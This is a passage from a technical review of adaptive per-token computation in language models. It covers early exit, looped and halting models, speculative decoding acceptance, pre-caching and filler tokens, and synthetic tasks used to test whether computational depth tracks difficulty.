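Comparing models of different sizes avoids the need to decode predictions from intermediate layers, because each model produces a complete prediction. If a small model makes the same prediction as a large one, the large model's extra computation didn't change the choice of that token.

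Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, compared two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The large model wrote answers totaling 7.6 million tokens, and the researchers checked which next token the small model would have chosen at each point. The models differed on 10.8 percent of tokens. Many differences were harmless, such as "let us" instead of "let's". To find the differences that changed the meaning, the researchers had the large model finish the sentence from each choice and a third model compare the results.

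| Type of question | Different token | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

The large model was nonetheless 4.8 times as accurate as the small one on AIME, a mathematics competition. Rare consequential differences can cause this gap because each one changes the text that follows. If such differences occurred independently at the 2.8 percent rate for mathematics, only 6 percent of 100-token passages would contain none, and solutions to AIME problems run to thousands of tokens.

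When the large model supplied only those few tokens where the meaning would have changed, the combination solved 16 of the 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved alone. That experiment used the large model to find the tokens, but Fu and colleagues then trained a router to find them from the small model's outputs alone. The router sent about 13 percent of tokens to the large model, and the combined system ran 2.8 times as fast as the large model with comparable accuracy. The router could rely partly on uncertainty, since the small model's entropy was 3.8 times as high on tokens that changed the meaning as on the rest.

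This is better evidence for varying computation across tokens than early agreement between layers, because it includes a usable policy and correct final answers. But the policy chooses between two separately trained models, so it doesn't show that a single model could save as much computation by varying its depth. The agreement rate also overstates the small model's ability, because that model was trained on a larger model's answers and, in the comparison, was given text the large model had written, with much of the reasoning already done.

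Speculative decoding makes a similar comparison routinely. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large model checks them together in a single pass. If the draft model gives a proposed token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the large model accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Averaged over the draft model's proposals, this gives

expected acceptance = Σₓ min(p(x), q(x))

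which is the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap can be high even when the models prefer different tokens. Suppose one model gives "big" 45 percent and "large" 40 percent, the other gives the reverse, and they agree on everything else. The top predictions differ, but the expected acceptance is 95 percent. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) measured both quantities on long reasoning texts. In all eight combinations of setup and token type, the draft's token was the large model's top choice less often than the acceptance probability would suggest.

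Acceptance rates also suggest that difficult tokens don't necessarily need more computation. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) used a 1.1-billion-parameter model to draft for a 7-billion-parameter one on code, mathematics, logic and chat. Within each domain, the correlation between entropy and acceptance was only −0.15 to −0.20. Chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate, probably because open-ended conversation has many reasonable next words and both models spread their probability over them. The larger model may be just as uncertain as the smaller one, in which case its extra computation adds little.

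However, acceptance rates for later tokens in a draft can be misleading. The large model discards everything after the first rejection, so it reaches the fourth proposed token only if it accepted the first three. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) found that these later positions mostly contain easy tokens, so it adjusted its acceptance rates for entropy.

### When looped models settle

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) recorded the iteration after which each token's top prediction stopped changing in eight looped models. In six of them, including the four Ouro models, 76 to 89 percent of generated tokens had settled after the first iteration. In a seventh, 96 percent had settled by the second iteration. Predictions settled gradually only in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, with 33 percent settled after one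 iteration and 90 percent after 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations.

Much of the computation in the first six models thus left the top token unchanged, but 73 to 88 percent of the total change in the predicted distribution came after the top token had settled. That later change can matter because raising the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59 nats, even if that token was already the top choice.

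Other studies follow a looped model's state as it approaches a fixed point, where another iteration would leave it unchanged. *FlyingStart* (2026) derives a condition under which this could justify giving tokens different depths. Suppose each iteration multiplies a token's distance from its fixed point by ρ, a number below 1. After k iterations the distance is

dₖ = ρᵏ · d₀

If all tokens have the same starting distance d₀ and the same ρ, they come within a given distance of their fixed points at the same iteration, so a per-token exit rule is equivalent to a fixed depth. The rule can do better only if tokens differ in d₀ or ρ. With ρ = 0.745, the average that *FlyingStart* reports for Huginn, a token needs 16 iterations to cover 99 percent of the distance to its fixed point, while a token with ρ = 0.5 would need seven.

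*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that tokens in the same sequence converge at different depths in Huginn. It counts a token as converged once every further iteration changes its state by less than 2 percent. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and position explained little of the variation in depth, with a correlation of 0.14.

### Logan's three policies

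Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured convergence and tested whether an exit rule could use it. The model has two ordinary layers, followed by a block of four layers that it can repeat, and then two more ordinary layers. It has 57 million parameters, but at eight loops it uses about as much computation per token as a standard 135-million-parameter model. Logan trained it on 12.9 billion tokens of educational web text and varied the number of loops randomly around an average of eight so that the model would work at many depths.

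After each loop, Logan measured the KL divergence between a token's new prediction and its previous one, and counted the prediction as still changing if the divergence exceeded 0.001.

| Loop | Loss at this uniform depth (nats) | Mean KL divergence from previous loop | Tokens still moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.371 | 0.39 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 3.217 | 0.032 | 96.3% |
| 6 | – | 0.0037 | 72.7% |
| 7 | – | 0.0014 | 33.0% |
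| 8 | 3.202 | 0.00054 | 10.0% |
| 16 | 3.203 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

Logan concludes that the median token has converged by about loop 6. Most tokens still changed by more than the threshold during the sixth loop, but two-thirds changed by less than the threshold during the seventh, so the typical token's prediction was nearly final after six loops. A tenth of tokens were still changing at loop 8.

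The type of token made a small difference. Under the exit rule, the model stopped after an average of 3.58 loops on spaces, 3.81 on numerals, 4.16 on punctuation and 4.25 on words. In a smaller model that Logan trained on simple children's stories, numerals took the most loops instead. Logan's explanation is that the stories contain simple arithmetic, which extra loops help with, whereas numbers on the web are often isolated and extra loops don't make them easier to predict.

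Logan compared three policies without changing the model's weights. The first ran every token for the same number of loops. The second needed no training and stopped each token once its prediction changed by less than a chosen amount. The third used a linear router that was trained on the model's behavior to predict from a token's state whether its top prediction would change again.

| Average loops | Loss with trained router (nats) | Loss at uniform depth (nats) | Loss with convergence exit (nats) |
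|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.385 | 3.272 | 3.231 |
| 4 | 3.313 | 3.203 | 3.201 |
| 5 | 3.268 | 3.199 | 3.192 |
| 6 | 3.236 | 3.196 | 3.190 |
| 7 | 3.210 | 3.192 | 3.189 |
| 8 | – | 3.189 | – |

Logan reports that the convergence exit matched the quality of uniform depth 8 with an average of 4.94 loops, 38 percent fewer. The router needed 7.99 loops, so it saved almost nothing. According to Logan, the exit rule does better because it measures whether a prediction has stopped changing, while the router has to estimate this from a single state.

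The 38 percent saving depends on tolerating a loss 0.003 nats higher, since the exit rule's loss was 3.192 at an average of five loops and the uniform model's was 3.189 at eight. Uniform depth also reached 3.192 at seven loops, so with the same tolerance for both policies the saving is about 29 percent. Running every token for four loops instead of eight would halve the number of loops and raise the loss by only 0.014 nats. Most of the apparent waste in this model came from running all tokens too long, and less came from giving every token the same depth. Varying depth by token mattered more at an average of three loops, where uniform depth would have needed about 3.6 loops to match the exit rule.

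Average depth also leaves out the computation the exit rule uses. To compare predictions, the model must run its last two layers and its vocabulary matrix after every loop. Based on the model's published dimensions, each check uses about 35 million weights and each loop about 15 million. At two operations per weight, and ignoring attention, using the exit rule with an average of 4.94 loops would take about 58 percent more operations than running every token for eight loops without checks. Checks take relatively less computation in larger models. Kaplan estimates that applying the vocabulary matrix takes as much computation as 9.2 layers in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 2.4 layers in one with 7 billion.

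Logan didn't achieve an actual speedup, because the test program ran every token to the maximum depth and then ignored the loops after the token's exit point. Running all tokens for five loops instead of eight was about 1.5 times as fast, which Logan treats as the best case if tokens never had to wait for slower ones. Logan tested the three policies on one main model with one random seed, using existing text rather than text the model generated. Logan also didn't compare the model with a standard transformer trained with the same amount of computation.

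### When a settled prediction could still improve

Further iterations can't improve the prediction for a token that has reached a fixed point, so Logan's measurements identify loops that some tokens don't need. They are less informative about tokens that are still moving. At loop 4, 96.3 percent of tokens were still moving, but about 97 percent of the improvement from looping had already occurred, and running all tokens for four more loops lowered the average loss by only 0.015 nats. A more direct test would record each token's loss at every depth, as researchers have done for Ouro.

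In models that haven't reached a fixed point, a small change between layers is an even weaker sign that a token can be decoded early. Kaplan tested whether a state could safely be decoded once it had nearly stopped changing between adjacent layers. The size of the change correlated only weakly (−0.12 to +0.11) with whether the early prediction was acceptable, and using it to choose which tokens to decode early worked no better than chance.

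Scoring early predictions by their agreement with the final one can also give them credit for matching its mistakes. Olszowiec and colleagues instead compared each iteration's predictions with the actual next tokens in the prompts. The two Ouro models tuned for reasoning usually predicted best at the first or second iteration. By the sixth, their loss was higher than at the first by 5 percent in the smaller model and 22 percent in the larger one. Both models had trained with only four iterations, but their predictions began to get worse before the fourth. Stopping such a model early could therefore improve its predictions while lowering their agreement with those at full depth.

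A model that exits early can also make serious errors even when most of its early predictions agree with the full model's. Kaplan let a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop halfway through its layers when it was confident, and set the confidence threshold so that 90 percent of the tokens it predicted early were acceptable under the full model. The model could stop early on 96 percent of tokens in arithmetic word problems, compared with 8 percent in explanations written in Chinese. By this measure, arithmetic needed the least depth of the seven kinds of text tested. Kaplan then tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 60 arithmetic problems, all of which it solved at full depth. With early exit at a confidence threshold of 0.7, it solved only 12. Yet 87 percent of its early predictions on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest rate for any kind of text.

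## Whether later tokens use the computation done on easy ones

Most measurements on trained models evaluate a layer by its effect on the prediction at the token it processes, so they miss any benefit to later tokens that read that token's keys and values. Suppose the last few layers have no effect on the prediction at a comma but lower the loss at each of the next 200 tokens by 0.001 nats. Skipping those layers at the comma would raise the total loss over the text by 0.2 nats, even though the loss at the comma would stay the same.

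This is the main objection to calling an easy token's computation wasted. In the optimization problem, the full marginal benefit of giving token i more computation is

marginal benefit = −∂Lᵢ/∂cᵢ − Σⱼ ∂Lⱼ/∂cᵢ

where the sum runs over all later tokens j. A token's own loss curve leaves out the whole sum.

Raposo and colleagues acknowledge in the Mixture-of-Depths paper that whether a token goes through a layer "impacts both the current step's prediction and future predictions via causal self-attention". Their router is trained on the model's total loss, so it can learn to send an easy token through a layer because later tokens need the result. In its second training stage, Ouro's halting head is trained only on whether another iteration improved the token's own prediction, so that stage doesn't teach it to continue for the benefit of later tokens. Raposo and colleagues also suggest making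 separate routing decisions for queries and keys, since a token that needs no update itself could still be useful for later tokens to attend to.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a token's states might help later tokens. One is pre-caching, where the model computes something at the current token that only later tokens need. The other is breadcrumbs, where the features most useful for the current prediction also happen to be useful later.

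Whether models pre-cache or only leave breadcrumbs matters for early exit. If breadcrumbs are the whole explanation, training does not reward further computation at a token once its own prediction is finished, so the token's own loss is a fair guide to when to stop. If models pre-cache, an easy token is a good place to prepare for later ones, because its own prediction needs few of the available layers.

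To separate the two, Wu, Morris and Levine changed how models learn. The loss ℓⱼ at position j depends on the computation at j and, through attention, on the computation at every earlier position i. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, ordinary training follows

gradient = Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with i < j train the model to do computation at one position that lowers the loss at later ones. Myopic training drops those terms. Later tokens can still read earlier states, but their losses no longer influence how the model computes those states. The myopia gap, which is a myopic model's loss minus an ordinary model's, measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

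The researchers first built a task in which pre-caching helps. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is xₙ if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it is on. A two-layer model can solve this by computing sin(10xₙ) at every position in its first layer and adding up ten of these values in its second, even though sin(10xₙ) doesn't help with the output at position n. If the model didn't compute these values in advance, it would have to compute ten sines within one layer.

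| Probability that the switch is on | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 3 in 10 | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| Always on | 1.26 | 0.007 |

These losses are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. The ordinary models had clearly learned to pre-cache, and a linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) from their first-layer states. They pre-cached even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90 percent chance that none of the next ten positions will need the value.

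Pre-caching mattered much less on natural text. Wu, Morris and Levine trained four versions of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens.

| Version | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current prediction, but reading the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| No keys or values from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

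Access to earlier tokens' states lowered the loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model got 94 percent of that benefit. The model that read the ordinary model's past states didn't have to prepare anything for later tokens, but its loss was just 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. Ordinary training therefore gives up very little accuracy on the current prediction to help later ones. Later tokens depend heavily on earlier ones in this model, but mostly through features that were already useful for the earlier predictions. However, the version without earlier keys and values lacked them at every layer, so its high loss doesn't show how much the upper layers contribute.

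The researchers continued training eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the myopic versions fell further behind as the models got larger. All eight models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of undoing what they had learned. On the other hand, the passages were only 64 tokens long, which left little later text that could use earlier computation.

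### Where the unneeded features come from

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 3.29 nats with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap of 0.76 that is six times the one in GPT-2. A stricter block on the gradient may explain part of the difference. Wu, Morris and Levine still let later losses train the matrices that turn earlier states into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues blocked that too. Their myopic models could therefore hardly learn to produce keys that later tokens' queries would match, which is a bigger handicap than being unable to plan.

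Rofin and colleagues also identify a third reason why a model computes features that the current prediction doesn't need. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns for some positions also appears at others. They studied a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and traced why it represents squares that have no effect on the next move. Shared weights contributed most, and pre-caching contributed less. This supports the idea that some computation is wasted, since a model may compute a feature on an easy token only because harder tokens elsewhere need it.

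The language experiments suggest that models mostly store intermediate information for later tokens, rather than a forecast of the coming words. In the story models, pre-caching made little difference to how well a probe could read parts of speech and grammatical relations, but it helped the model track how far into the story a passage was. In Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues removed individual features and measured the ratio of the effect on later predictions to the effect on the next one. Features with an unusually high or low ratio were more often related to code and other formal text. Features with a high ratio were less useful than others for predicting tokens up to five places ahead.

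How far ahead a model prepares depends on its training. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before an output mostly concerned the next few tokens, but reached further when the training task required it. *LightMTP* (2026) studied models trained to predict several future tokens at once. Storing more information about future tokens eventually made their next-token predictions worse at the scale tested. Models may have spare capacity for this preparation at easy tokens, but the experiments don't compare easy tokens with hard ones.

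### Tokens with little content of their own

Filler tokens are a more direct way to test whether later tokens use the computation done on easy ones. They are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. Predicting the next dot is trivial, so nearly all the computation on the dots seems wasted if we judge it only by the loss on the dots themselves. If adding them makes the answer more accurate, later tokens must be using something from those positions.

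*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested whether filler tokens help models answer questions that require recalling two numbers and adding them without writing out any steps. With 50 dots before the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21.1 to 24.1 percent. With 50 counting numbers as filler, Kimi K2's rose from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that a longer prompt isn't enough by itself. Attention only reaches backward, so the computation at tokens before the question can't use the question.

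Models seem to learn to use computation at filler positions without special training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) inserted filler into prompts for question answering and mathematics. This improved performance, especially in smaller models, and the paper traces the improvement to pretraining. It also interprets attention maps as showing useful computation at the filler positions, but this is weaker evidence, because a token can receive attention without its computation affecting the answer.

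Wu, Morris and Levine connected filler to pre-caching by training models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros made the ordinary model more accurate and the myopic one less accurate. Their explanation is that ordinary training rewards intermediate work at the padding positions, whereas myopic training does not, and the myopic model also has to find the relevant digits in a longer input.

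Designers can also train tokens for this purpose. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes pause tokens, which give a model extra positions to compute in before it answers, and gist tokens, which compress a long context into a few states that later tokens can reuse.

There is much less evidence that ordinary punctuation plays a similar role. When Rofin and colleagues strengthened Gemma 2's most strongly pre-cached features, the model wrote more code and punctuation. This links pre-caching to text with a lot of punctuation but doesn't show that a comma stores a summary of the clause before it. Graves's networks took extra steps at commas and full stops, but those steps could have helped with the next prediction rather than later ones.

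Filler experiments change the number of tokens but not the depth of computation on each one. They show that later tokens can use computation done on trivial tokens, but they don't show how much of that computation happens in the layers or iterations that early exit would skip.

### Removing a stopped token's deeper keys and values

*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* tested the effect of those skipped iterations directly. Its looped models have 140, 370 and 770 million parameters and run up to eight iterations per token, but their halting heads stop after about three on average. The comparison model has no halting head and runs every token for the same average number of iterations. When the researchers scored whole texts in one pass, the halting models did better by 0.020 to 0.025 BPB.

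In that kind of scoring, a stopped token's prediction is fixed, but the model keeps processing the token, which still supplies keys and values at the later iterations. A model generating one text at a time wouldn't have them. The researchers hid these entries from later tokens in one test, and in another replaced them with the keys and values from the iteration where the token stopped. The table gives the halting model's BPB minus the comparison model's, so a negative number means the halting model predicts better. The results for hidden and reused entries come from text that follows a 512-token prompt processed at full depth.

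| Parameters | All keys and values present | Deeper ones hidden | Last computed ones reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | −0.020 | +0.043 | −0.019 |
| 370 million | −0.022 | +0.035 | −0.020 |
| 770 million | −0.025 | +0.028 | −0.022 |

Hiding the entries turned a lead into a larger deficit, while reuse brought the models to within 0.001 to 0.003 BPB of their original lead. Reuse gives the stopped token no extra computation, so it can't restore anything that the skipped iterations would have produced. In these models, the skipped iterations therefore contributed very little to later tokens, as long as the stopped tokens remained visible. The deficit from hiding the entries is not evidence that later tokens depend heavily on the deep computation of easy ones. Generating token by token with a real store of keys and values, on 64 texts, gave nearly the same results.

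The damage from hiding the deeper entries probably comes from a mismatch with training, where every token had keys and values at every iteration. With those entries hidden, a token in its sixth iteration can attend only to itself, the prompt and the few other tokens that reached that iteration. Attention weights must add up to one, so those tokens receive weight that the model would normally spread over the whole text.

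Running the same model at a uniform depth supports this explanation. When every token in the 370-million-parameter model ran for three iterations instead of eight, no token had any deeper keys or values, yet the loss rose by only 0.006 BPB. Hiding those entries under the exit rule, which left them present for some tokens and missing for others, raised the loss by 0.057 BPB.

The first token of a text had an especially large effect. Rounding in the halting probabilities made it stop after one iteration even when the exit rule let no other token stop early, and hiding the deeper entries of that token alone increased loss by 0.010 to 0.052 BPB. A first token has no earlier text to summarize, so later tokens can hardly be reading stored context from it, but they seem to rely on it being present at every iteration. After a one-token prompt, the halting models' deficit was 0.058 to 0.082 BPB if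 the first token stayed visible and 0.124 to 0.196 BPB if it didn't.

How a system handles a stopped token's missing keys and values also matters. In the two larger models, computing them from the token's last state, as CALM does, worked worse than hiding them. In CALM's own experiments, however, copying states worked well and copying keys and values did harm. The results probably differ because each layer of a standard transformer has its own key and value matrices, so one layer's keys don't suit the next layer's queries. A looped model uses the same matrices at every iteration, so each layer can reuse its own keys and values. But most of its layers never received the copied state as an input in training.

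Training a model with the deeper entries hidden would test the mismatch explanation more directly, but *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* leaves that to future work. The small value of the skipped iterations may also be specific to these models, because their training strongly encouraged early stopping, which concentrated the useful work in the first few iterations. Larger models may pre-cache more, as the Pythia results suggest. But the result isn't confined to small looped models, since Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the upper half of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had little effect on predictions for later tokens.

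### Why reuse did less for Ouro

In the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, reuse didn't reverse the increase in loss. At the threshold that stopped tokens earliest, hiding their deeper entries while keeping the first token visible raised the loss by 0.075 BPB, and reuse raised it by 0.077 BPB. The results for the larger Ouro model are inconclusive because the first token usually stopped after one iteration and the reuse test didn't protect it.

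One possible reason is that Ouro's keys and values change more after a token stops. At later iterations, its keys differed from the reused ones by 31 percent, compared with 13 to 18 percent in the models where reuse worked. Its values differed by about 60 percent, compared with 20 to 26 percent in those models. But in models that the researchers had trained with less pressure to stop early, the keys and values changed about as much as Ouro's, and reuse still recovered 91 to 102 percent of the performance lost through hiding.

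Those models aren't a close match for Ouro, though. Their tokens ran for more than six of eight iterations even at the earliest stopping threshold, so reuse had few iterations to fill in. Ouro's tokens stopped after fewer than three of four iterations, and running every token in the larger Ouro model for four iterations instead of two lowers the loss from 1.76 to 1.25 BPB. Ouro's later tokens may therefore be missing information that reusing old entries couldn't replace. No experiment has tested this.

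### Charging a policy for its effect on later tokens

A measurement should compare the loss over the whole continuation, not just at the token that stopped early. For a single token i, the cost of stopping is

cost = Σⱼ≥ᵢ [Lⱼ(i stops early) − Lⱼ(i runs in full)]

Adding up these effects on loss for individual tokens doesn't give the effect of a whole policy. If only one token stops early, later tokens can still read the deeper keys and values of all the others, but if most tokens stop early, few of those entries are left. Testing a policy therefore requires running it with all its early stops in effect and comparing its total loss with that of a uniform-depth baseline. If the policy also stops prompt tokens early, the test should too, since processing the prompt at full depth made hiding much less harmful.

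During the test, later tokens should be able to read only the keys and values that the policy would have computed. Ouro's released code doesn't meet this condition because it runs all four iterations for every token. Under that scoring, the larger Ouro model shows no measurable drop in quality at a threshold of 0.9. Hiding the deeper entries while keeping the first token visible raises the loss by 0.017 BPB, even though hardly any tokens stop early at that threshold.

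The total should also include the computation used to fill the gaps. Reuse added no measurable time in the smaller looped models, but copying states forward, as CALM does, takes some computation. Some early-exit systems compute the missing entries in a later pass, so they only postpone part of the work.

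## Tests on tasks whose difficulty is known

To check whether a policy gives more computation to the tokens that need it, researchers have to know which tokens those are. They can't tell from natural text, because nobody can separate a token's avoidable loss from the uncertainty in the text itself. Running a token at every depth measures how one trained model uses extra iterations, but not how much work the prediction requires.

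Moosa and colleagues point out that most studies of adaptive computation make claims about individual tokens but evaluate them with scores on whole tasks. Such a score can depend as much on the architecture or the training method as on which tokens received more computation. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (*Inside the Loop*, 2026) add that natural text has no record of the correct intermediate steps to compare with a model's internal states. Synthetic tasks avoid both problems, because the program that generates each example also determines how much work that example takes.

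### Working out one expression

One such task comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which uses synthetic problems to compare model designs. The model reads an arithmetic expression and must give its value modulo 23, the remainder after division by 23, as a single token. Each operator comes before its two operands, so the expression needs no brackets:

+ × 7 9 − 4 15

This means (7 × 9) + (4 − 15). Working it out takes three steps:

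7 × 9 = 63, and 63 − 46 = 17

4 − 15 = −11, and −11 + 23 = 12

17 + 12 = 29, and 29 − 23 = 6

Each step replaces two numbers with one. An expression with L operators contains L + 1 numbers, so reducing it to a single number takes L steps, except in cases such as multiplication by zero.

The number of operators determines the total work, but not the number of iterations a looped model needs. The product and the difference in the example don't depend on each other, so a model could compute both in one iteration and finish in the next. An expression with 16 operators could take as few as five parallel rounds, or 16 if each operation needs the result of the one before.

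Sesodia and colleagues studied a task whose steps have a stricter order. A model reads the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and reports which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. None of their models that applied eight or fewer layers in total solved the task. Three looped models that applied 32 layers in total each solved it in at least four of five training runs, so extra depth helped. In the model that ran a four-layer block eight times, simple classifiers could identify the intermediate nodes from its states one after another. On four-hop problems, they could identify the answer after the fourth iteration. But models with more or fewer iterations available covered a different number of hops per iteration, so a test of adaptive depth should look for depth that rises with difficulty, not for a particular number of iterations.

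### Deciding before the loop or during it

Moosa and colleagues built a looped model called ANIRA for such tests. It has an ordinary layer, a repeatable block, and another ordinary layer, with 5 to 14 million parameters in all. In one version, which can be called the early decider, a small network reads each token's state after the first layer and sets the number of iterations before the loop starts. The other version, the running decider, has a halting head with an exit threshold of 0.5.

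A running decider can imitate any early decider if it doesn't use what happens in the loop. An early decider doesn't receive the later states, so it could imitate every running decider only if it were large enough to do the loop's work itself. To prevent this, Moosa and colleagues kept both deciders to about 8 percent of the parameters.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = prediction loss on the answer + γ · KL(q ‖ p), where p(d) ∝ b⁻ᵈ

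Here q is the decider's probability distribution over depths for a token, and p is a fixed distribution that favors shallow depths when b is greater than 1. Written out, the second part is

KL(q ‖ p) = log b · (expected depth) − (entropy of q) + constant

The entropy term keeps the decider from converging on a single depth too soon. The depth term adds the same penalty per iteration for every token, as the optimal allocation requires. For the arithmetic task, γ is 0.1 and b is 1.25, so raising the average depth by one iteration adds about 0.022 to the loss. The loss contains no information about which problems are hard.

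ANIRA freezes stopped tokens during both training and use, so it avoids the mismatch between the two that raised the loss when researchers hid the deeper entries in other looped models.

### Depth rises with difficulty

Moosa and colleagues trained ANIRA on four kinds of task:

| Task | What varies | Maximum iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 3 to 16 operators | 14 |
| Graph dependencies | 3 to 30 nodes | 6 |
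| Classical algorithms, 23 tasks | Size of the input | 6 |
| Synthetic grammar | Ambiguity at each token | 6 |

In the graph task, the model lists every node that a given node depends on, directly or indirectly, in a fixed order. No node has more than four links in either direction, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. The classical algorithms include sorting, binary search and finding shortest paths. The benchmark supplies worked steps for these algorithms, but Moosa and colleagues removed the steps so that the model had to compute each answer internally.

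On arithmetic and graphs, both deciders used more iterations for larger problems, and accuracy was 94.3 percent on arithmetic and 100 percent on graphs. The running decider consistently needed fewer iterations than the early one. During training, both first increased the number of iterations, often close to the maximum, and then reduced it without losing accuracy. On the classical algorithms, the number of iterations also generally rose with input size, though sometimes only slightly. For sorting, it stayed between roughly 2.4 and 3 as lists grew from 4 to 36 items.

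These results show that the deciders tracked problem size, but not that varying the depth improved accuracy. On arithmetic, a looped model without a decider was also nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on. Larger problems are also longer, so a decider could respond to the length of the input rather than to how much work was left.

The grammar task avoids the second problem because difficulty varies from token to token within a string. A set of 35 rules generates strings of three symbols, and at some points the string so far is compatible with many more structures than at others. Moosa and colleagues ran a parser, a program that works out these structures, and recorded its workload at each token. They then computed the rank correlation between this workload and expected depth, which is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order.

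| Parser's measure at each token | Early decider | Running decider |
|---|---|---|
| Partial structures under consideration | +0.67 | +0.46 |
| Completed phrases | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Additions performed | +0.62 | +0.46 |
| Multiplications performed | +0.65 | +0.49 |

The correlations all have the expected signs, since a completed phrase reduces the ambiguity. The researchers set b to 1 for this task, which makes log b zero and removes the penalty on depth. Depth therefore followed ambiguity even with no reward for stopping early. But the grammar chooses between rules at random, so the next symbol is probably also harder to predict at ambiguous points, no matter how much a model computes. The correlations don't distinguish tokens that need more computation from tokens that are simply unpredictable.

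Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, reports a similar pattern in models with 1.2 million parameters. A router kept 34 percent of layer updates active for copying a list and 73 percent for sorting one. The router's initial setting already kept about 73 percent active, so on average training lowered the activity for copying and left it unchanged for sorting. This makes the result weaker evidence that the router learned what sorting requires.

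### What the deciders respond to

Moosa and colleagues fitted a regression to find out what determined the depth of each answer token in the graph task. Each coefficient is the change in the expected number of iterations when a feature increases by one unit, for graphs of the same size.

| Feature of the node just listed | Early decider | Running decider |
|---|---|---|
| Answer nodes that depend directly on it | +0.134 | +0.168 |
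| Its depth in the search | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Nodes available to list at that point | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Nodes that become available after it | −0.079 | −0.286 |

Moosa and colleagues conclude that the early decider relies on the visible structure of the graph, while the running decider follows the progress of the search. The contrast is clearest for search depth, which had almost no effect on the early decider. But the running decider also used structure, since it responded to direct links at least as strongly as the early one did. The two differed more in how much they relied on the size of the graph. When the regression included size, that variable on its own accounted for 28 percent of the variation in the early decider's depth and 5 percent in the running decider's.

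On arithmetic, the early decider spent many of its iterations on the question, before the model reached the answer. Moosa and colleagues fitted a formula to these allocations that explains about 63 percent of their variation. Applied to the expression above, it gives:

| Token | + | × | 7 | 9 | − | 4 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

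The minus sign gets the most iterations, although neither of its operands has appeared yet. By then the model has read all of × 7 9, so it is probably computing the product. In longer expressions, an operator that follows a completed part gets another 0.6 iterations for each operator in that part.

The prediction loss covers only answer tokens, while the penalty on depth covers every token. The five iterations at the minus sign can therefore reduce the total loss only if they help predict the answer. This directly supports the objection that later tokens use computation done on earlier ones. A rule based only on how much computation improves each token's own prediction would cut these iterations.

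### More iterations without better answers

The training data for the classical algorithms covered only some input sizes. Accuracy fell sharply at other sizes, even those that lay between two training sizes, while the deciders continued to give larger inputs more iterations. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned solutions for particular sizes instead of the general algorithm.

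Varying the depth did not cause this failure. Moosa and colleagues tested both versions of ANIRA, a looped model without a decider, and an ordinary transformer without shared weights on arithmetic expressions. All four were nearly perfect up to 16 operators, and their accuracy fell quickly beyond that. The ANIRA version with the running decider lost accuracy most slowly but still did poorly on the longest expressions.

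This failure affects how to read any graph of depth against difficulty. A decider can detect that a problem is large and run more iterations that don't help the model solve it. Depth then tracks difficulty even though the marginal benefit of the extra iterations is close to zero.

### Separating the states from the stopping rule

Popescu and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish bad stopping decisions from weak intermediate states. They used the same arithmetic task, with up to 10 operators, and a looped model that applied a block of four layers up to six times. Their stopping rules chose one depth for each whole expression, not for each token.

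In the usual joint training, the head's probabilities also determine how much training each iteration gets. If ℓₜ is the loss after iteration t and qₜ(x) is the head's probability of stopping there on input x, the training loss is

joint training: Σₜ qₜ(x) · ℓₜ + β · KL(q ‖ π)

where π is a preset distribution over depths. Popescu and colleagues compared this with a loss that has no head:

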